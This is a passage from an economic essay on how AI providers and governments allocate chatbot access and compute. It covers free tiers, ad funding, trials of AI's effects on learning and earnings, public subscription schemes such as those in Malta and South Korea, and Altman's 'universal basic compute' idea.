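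The weak point in the case for equal limits is the assumption that a heavy user's last request is worth less than a light user's first. A programmer's hundredth request of the day may fix a fault that affects thousands of people, while a casual user's first may be trivial. Selling extra usage above the cap, as OpenAI does with credits, helps the programmer whose employer will pay, but not a student with an equally useful project and no money. A cap that applied only while requests were queuing would help both. The student, for example, could run agents overnight on idle chips.

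## Who should get free access, and how much?

Most people who use AI chatbots pay nothing, so what most users get when chips are short depends on the terms of free tiers. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that about 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users paid for it. A provider chooses how many requests free users may send, which model answers them and whether subscribers are served first. Governments can also buy access for their citizens, or give them money and let them decide whether to spend it on AI.

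### Why providers give answers away

A free tier is a cheap way to find customers. If 5 of every 100 users pay $20 a month, they bring in $100 a month. If the other 95 each ask 20 short questions a day, serving all of them costs about $11 a month at the prices estimated earlier for an open model. Free users also supply training data, since OpenAI may train its models on their ChatGPT messages unless they opt out.

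Since February 2026, OpenAI has also earned advertising revenue from free ChatGPT users. Only people on the Free plan and Go, a cheap paid plan, see the ads, according to 界面新闻's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告业务扩展至26个新国家和地区，已有逾10万广告商投放* (2026). In late August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that ads were bringing in revenue at an annualized rate of $1 billion and helping to fund a service with more than a billion weekly users. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers grew from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. By then, the ads ran in 89 countries and ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

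At the August rate, ads earned about a dollar a year per weekly user. In July 2025, ChatGPT users sent about 26 messages a week each. If every reply were 1,000 tokens long and cost 0.02 cents, a year of replies would cost 27 cents per user, which ad revenue would cover. If OpenAI's models cost ten times as much to run, the replies would cost $2.70, and ad revenue would cover little more than a third of that.

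Advertising changes which free users a provider wants to serve. Suppose advertisers would pay $10 a year to reach an American and 50 cents to reach a Pakistani. If serving each user costs 27 cents a year, both are worth serving. If it costs $2.70, only the American is, unless the provider expects the Pakistani to subscribe one day. The topic matters too, because a question about renovating a kitchen attracts advertisers and one about fractions mostly doesn't. If providers come to depend on ads, they may allocate free capacity partly by how much advertisers will pay.

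### Who the free users are

The best data on ChatGPT's users come from OpenAI. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) studied messages on the Free, Plus and Pro plans up to mid-2025, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, about a tenth of the world's adults. Adults under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. About a tenth of messages asked for tutoring or teaching.

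OpenAI reports that by May 2025 adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. But use can grow faster in a country that starts with few users even if a smaller share of its people take it up. If use rises from 1% to 5% of people in one country and from 25% to 50% in another, it has grown four times as fast in the first but by only 4 percentage points, compared with 25 in the second.

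The study's data record each user's country and plan, but it pools free and paying users, so it doesn't show how many people in poor countries pay. Probably few do, because a $20 subscription costs 4% of a $500 monthly wage, the same share as a $200 subscription for someone earning $5,000 a month.

Studies from outside OpenAI have looked more closely at poorer countries, but not at their poorest people. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its main title with OpenAI's paper, collected chat histories in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Two-thirds of the participants were men, median ages ranged from 24 in Pakistan to 32 in Brazil, and all of them did paid online micro-work. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) sampled up to 250 users of Microsoft's free Bing Copilot per country in 2024, and left out anyone with fewer than five conversations. Neither sample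 includes people who tried a chatbot once and gave up or who lack a decent internet connection, and a free plan does little for these people.

### What free users get

Free plans usually allow a few requests to a strong model and more to a weaker one. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, free users could send it ten messages every five hours before ChatGPT moved them to a smaller version. Plus subscribers could send 80 every three hours, about 13 times as many per hour.

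Free users also bear much of the risk of a shortage, since OpenAI's variable limits may shrink their allowance when demand is high. A guaranteed minimum would have to hold even at the busiest hour, which no free tier now promises.

Guaranteeing everyone a minimum amount of ordinary chat would take few chips. Suppose a provider guaranteed a billion people 20 replies a day of 1,000 tokens each, and demand varied over the day as on the marketplace that Zhu measured. Demand would peak at about 335 million tokens a second. Epoch AI estimated that the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second for short prompts, so the guarantee would take less than 2% of them. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, as in long agent sessions, it would take two-thirds. A universal minimum is therefore feasible for questions and answers, even if the model were several times larger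 than the one Epoch AI assumed, but not for agents.

### Does access make people better off?

The case for a guaranteed minimum of free access depends on AI raising people's earnings or learning, because people without access would then fall behind those who have it. Several randomised trials have tested parts of this claim, with mixed results.

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks in 2023 and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time, and the quality of their work rose by 18%. The weaker writers gained most, which suggests that wider access could narrow gaps between workers.

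In a trial in Kenya, however, equal access to AI widened the gap between stronger and weaker businesses. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners an AI adviser that they could consult over WhatsApp. On average it had no detectable effect on their business results. Owners who had been doing well before the trial gained about 15%, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse, possibly because they asked for help with harder problems.

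In schools, how much pupils learn with AI depends heavily on how they use it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested chatbots with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group on practice problems, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of that drop. In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, pupils who used Microsoft's Copilot with a teacher's guidance in after-school sessions scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher after six weeks, a large effect. But the control group had no sessions, so some of the gain may have come from the extra supervised study.

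Effects on pay are harder to find. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official pay records and found that, two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had changed earnings and hours by less than 1%. That study wasn't a trial, and AI models have improved a lot since then.

None of these studies compared a free plan with a paid one, the comparison that matters most for deciding how generous a free tier should be. They support teaching people to use AI at least as strongly as they support giving them more of it. Chatterji and colleagues also found that educated people in well-paid professions were much more likely to use ChatGPT for work, so an equal free allowance may still raise the incomes of the well-off most.

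### Cash or access

Economists often prefer to give people money, because recipients know what they need. Suppose a government pays $20 a month for a subscription that a family values at $6. The family would be $14 better off with the cash.

Altman helped fund a large American cash trial that gave more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month, according to TechSpot. In results published in 2024, people who received $1,000 spent about $310 a month more than the comparison group, with the biggest increases in food, rent and transport. A family short of rent money probably wouldn't choose an AI subscription.

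But governments and universities can pay less than $20. In 2025 California State University agreed to pay about $17 million for 18 months of ChatGPT for more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff, or about $1.80 a month each. A student who values the service at $6 a month gains more from that deal than from $1.80 in cash. An AI company can offer such prices because serving additional light users costs it little, at least when it has spare chips.

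A provider can't easily give out cash, because people would open accounts just to collect it. Akbarpour and colleagues show that when a dollar is worth more to a group, such as students, than to the seller, the best substitute for cash is often a free basic option alongside a better one that people pay for, as long as everyone in the group wants the good.

Suppose 100 students would each pay between $10 and $20 a month for a strong model, with the amounts spread evenly, and half as much for a weak one. The provider can serve 50 students on each model.

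| | Price of weak model | Price of strong model | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market prices | $5 | $12.50 | $875 |
| Free basic option | $0 | $7.50 | $375 |

At market prices, the weak model costs $5, the most that the student who values it least would pay. The strong model costs $7.50 more, which is what a student in the middle of the range would pay for the upgrade. If the provider makes the weak model free, it must also cut the price of the strong one by $5, or too few students would buy it. The same 50 students still get the strong model, and all 100 are $5 better off. If a dollar is worth 1.2 to a student and 1 to the provider, the students' gain is worth 600 and the provider's loss is worth 500.

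This argument requires everyone in the group to want the good. If some students had no use for AI and would pay nothing, the provider would already have to offer the weak model for free to get everyone to take one of the two models, so it could not cut the price further. The condition holds better for food than for chatbots, though chatbots may be getting closer to meeting it.

With many levels of quality instead of two, the free option reduces efficiency somewhat, because the seller hands out the free levels at random. Akbarpour and colleagues give a formula for the share of a group that the free option should serve when every member needs money equally. For students who would pay $10 to $20, that share is 47% if a dollar is worth 1.1 times as much to them as to the seller, 71% if it is worth 1.2 times as much, and 100% if it is worth at least 1.33 times as much. For students who would pay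 $1 to $11, the share is 15% at 1.1 times and 22% at 1.2 times, and it reaches 100% only at 1.83 times or more.

If the seller can pay cash to the group, the argument for a free option mostly disappears, except when a low willingness to pay signals hardship within the group. Even then, the best free share in the researchers' example never exceeds about 20%.

They defend giving everyone on food stamps the same free benefit because recipients are all fairly poor and would pay similar amounts. For housing, they say a cheap basic option with paid upgrades works better, because in some countries a third of households qualify for aid and the amounts they would pay vary widely. Students who use AI vary at least as much, from those who want an essay checked to those who run coding agents all night. So offering students a free basic plan and a discount on a better one should do more good than giving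 them all the best plan for free.

The model assumes a fixed supply of each quality, but a provider can move chips from a strong AI model to a weak one, so the percentages shouldn't be taken too literally.

### Programmes that already exist

Providers run the simplest schemes themselves. In November, OpenAI offered a free year of ChatGPT Plus to researchers in science, mathematics and engineering at selected Indian institutions, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). A provider can start or end such a scheme overnight. It also chooses whom to help, and researchers are more attractive to it than unemployed people because they may persuade their universities to buy access.

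Governments can reach people whom providers have no commercial reason to serve. In Malta, residents who finish a free course on using AI get a year of ChatGPT Plus, according to OpenAI. Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* puts the number of eligible residents at about 574,000 and notes that nobody has disclosed the price. At $20 a month, a year for all of them would cost about $138 million. By early November about 50,000 people had applied and 32,000 had finished the course, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. The economy minister refused to publish the contract but offered to let the opposition member who had asked for it read it in confidence. Without the price, Maltese taxpayers can't tell whether cash or a smaller plan would have done more good.

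Requiring the course screens out people who don't care about AI, and given the school trials, the course may be worth more than the subscription. But a parent with two jobs may want the subscription and not have time for the course. A requirement like this directs help to the poor only if it deters richer people more than poorer ones.

Malaysia announced another 100,000 free AI subscriptions for young people in October after a strong response to the scheme (Abd. Halim, 2026, *100,000 lagi langganan AI percuma untuk anak muda*). Age is easy to check, and young people use chatbots heavily, but age is a poor guide to who lacks money.

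South Korea plans to give everyone in the country free AI with no usage limits. *Can AI be a public utility?* (Han, 2026) reports that officials there compare the ability to use AI to knowing arithmetic or the Korean alphabet. The government chose three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, from six applicants (Nam, 2026, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*). The groups must use Korean models and share up to 512 Nvidia B200 chips this year, and the state plans to pay the running costs from 2027. The services are due to launch on 15 December (Telecompaper, *Korea to launch govt-backed AI for All services on 15 December*).

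At Epoch AI's estimated speed for short prompts, 512 of those chips could give 20 replies a day to only about 8.5 million of the country's roughly 52 million people. If Koreans used the service only as much as the average person used ChatGPT in 2025, the chips could serve about 46 million. The service could reach more people if the companies add chips of their own or use smaller models, which run faster, but it would reach far fewer if prompts are longer. Well before the launch, Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, reported doubts about how efficient the models would be and what the tokens would cost. If demand exceeds what the chips can serve, a service with no price and no limits will have to make people queue.

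Public computing centres allocate time on their machines by merit. Britain's Isambard-AI, a £225 million machine with 5,448 Nvidia chips, serves researchers who apply for time on it, and America's National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot works similarly. Reviewers can favour a project with great social value and no money, which no auction would do. The process is slow, though, and applying takes work. If 100 teams each spend ten hours on an application and 25 succeed, each award has taken 40 hours of researchers' time. That is reasonable for a month of heavy computing but far too much for a chat subscription.

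| Programme | Who qualifies | Size | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malta | Residents who finish a course | 32,000 finishers by November 2026 | Secret; $7.7 million at list price if all take it up |
| South Korea | Everyone | Up to 512 chips in 2026 | About $18 million a year at $4 per chip-hour |
| California State University | Students and staff | About 523,000 people | About $17 million for 18 months |
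| Isambard-AI | Researchers, by application | 5,448 chips | £225 million to set up |

On these figures, a bulk contract for a large group costs very little per person. A small country that negotiated a price like California State University's could cover 574,000 people for about $12 million a year.

### A share of the chips for everyone

In May 2024, Sam Altman suggested a more radical scheme on the All-In podcast. As transcribed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*, he wondered whether the future might look more like "Universal Basic Compute" than universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of the computing power behind GPT-7, then a hypothetical model, and could use it, sell it or donate it to cancer research. He gave no further detail.

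People could sell their slices, so the scheme would be close to a cash payment that rises and falls with the price of compute. It would have the same advantages as tradable allowances and the same weakness, which is that someone would have to make sure nobody claims two slices.

The slices would also be small at today's prices. Renting out the 3.4 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate at $4 an hour all year would bring in about $119 billion. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so renting out all of it would bring in roughly $300 billion, or about $3 a month for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. This assumes that the owners hand over every chip, including those they use for training. Companies are adding chips quickly, so the slices should grow, though rents would probably fall as supply rises.

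An income of $36 a year would matter to someone living on $2 a day, but it would not replace a wage in any country. Altman was imagining a time when AI does much of the world's work, and compute might then be worth many times more. But a government wanting to share that wealth could tax the companies that own the chips and pay out money, so people in poor countries would not have to find a buyer for their slice of compute.

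### Is a weaker model good enough?

Free users mostly get smaller models, which need far less chip time per answer. That may not matter for much of what people ask, since a small model can already explain fractions or tidy up a letter. In Chatterji and colleagues' data, practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up about 77% of conversations, while computer programming made up 4.2% of messages. But these shares partly reflect what the models of the time could do. People who joined ChatGPT years ago have kept sending more messages, which Chatterji and colleagues attribute partly to better models, so what counts as a decent minimum will probably rise too.

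As small models improve, free users get better answers without anyone spending more on them. That is enough for uses whose value doesn't depend on what other people have. A child who understands fractions has gained just as much if a richer child has a better tutor. But in job applications, court cases and contests for university places, having a weaker model than your rival can hurt even if the model is good. Weak models can also be a poor choice for hard questions, because users who get a bad answer may ask again, which uses up the compute saved, or, worse, believe it.

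In Akbarpour and colleagues' model, when a seller can check who is eligible and gives that group everything free, the group should usually get goods of middling quality, while paying customers get both the worst and the best. The best goods earn the most from people who will pay a lot for them. The worst earn little from anyone, so the seller loses little by leaving them to the least keen paying customers. For AI, this suggests giving a verified group, such as pupils at poor schools, a mid-range model instead of the weakest one.

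For everyone else, a mixed allowance would probably work better than either model alone. OpenAI's Plus limits this autumn allowed about seventy messages with GPT-6 Luna for each one with GPT-6 Astra. If that ratio reflects chip time, 20 Luna replies a day for a week use as much of it as two Astra replies. A free plan could offer both for twice the chip time of the Luna replies alone, and let users choose which two questions each week go to Astra, the stronger model.
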